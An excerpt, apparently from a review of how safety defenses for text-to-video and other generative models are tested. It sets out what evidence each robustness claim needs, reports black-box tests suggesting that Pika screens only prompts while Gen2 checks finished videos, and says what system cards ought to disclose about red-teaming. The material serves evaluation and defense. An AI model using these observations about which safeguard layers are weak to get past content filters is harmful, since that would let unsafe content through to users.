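| Claim | Evidence needed |
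|---|---|
| The method reduces harm from ordinary requests | Harmful and harmless prompts with several seeds, an undefended comparison and a checked judge |
| It resists certain existing attacks | Prompts from those attacks, with proof that they work on the undefended model |
| It resists users who can only send prompts, up to a stated number of attempts | Searches by software and people against the complete system, with more and more attempts until success levels off |
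| It resists attackers who have the weights and know the defense | Gradient searches with soft and hard prompts, with the safeguard on and off; pooled results; released code and a re-test by outsiders |

The published experiments on REINS, SafeCA and Latent Variable Defense support claims about particular existing attacks, though there are gaps in how the researchers checked the judge and the harmless requests. The experiments don't support claims about users who adapt their prompts to the defense, but the three methods might still pass a test with such users.

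### Commercial video models

The same table applies to companies, but outsiders can test only some of its requirements. When Miao and colleagues tested Pika and Gen2 in 2024, they had to infer each service's safeguards from the results. Pika seemed to screen only prompts, and GPT-4 judged 22.3% of its videos for pornographic prompts unsafe. Gen2 seemed to check finished videos, and its rate was 0.4%. The difference is consistent with their explanation, but they couldn't switch off either safeguard to confirm it.

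More recent tests have the same limitation. The success rates that Zou and colleagues report for TrajShield on commercial models measure its effect combined with that of whatever protections the companies had in place at the time. They don't show how the companies test their own safeguards.

The developer has to provide that information, usually in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Readers can't judge the result from a statement that red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) tried the model before release. Readers need to know whether the testers attacked the final safeguards or an earlier version, how many attempts they made per goal, and whether they were still finding new failures when they stopped. The developer should also report who or what judged the videos and how many harmless requests the system refused. If the card gives only the share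 of a fixed prompt list that the safeguards blocked, it supports a claim only about those prompts, however long the list is.
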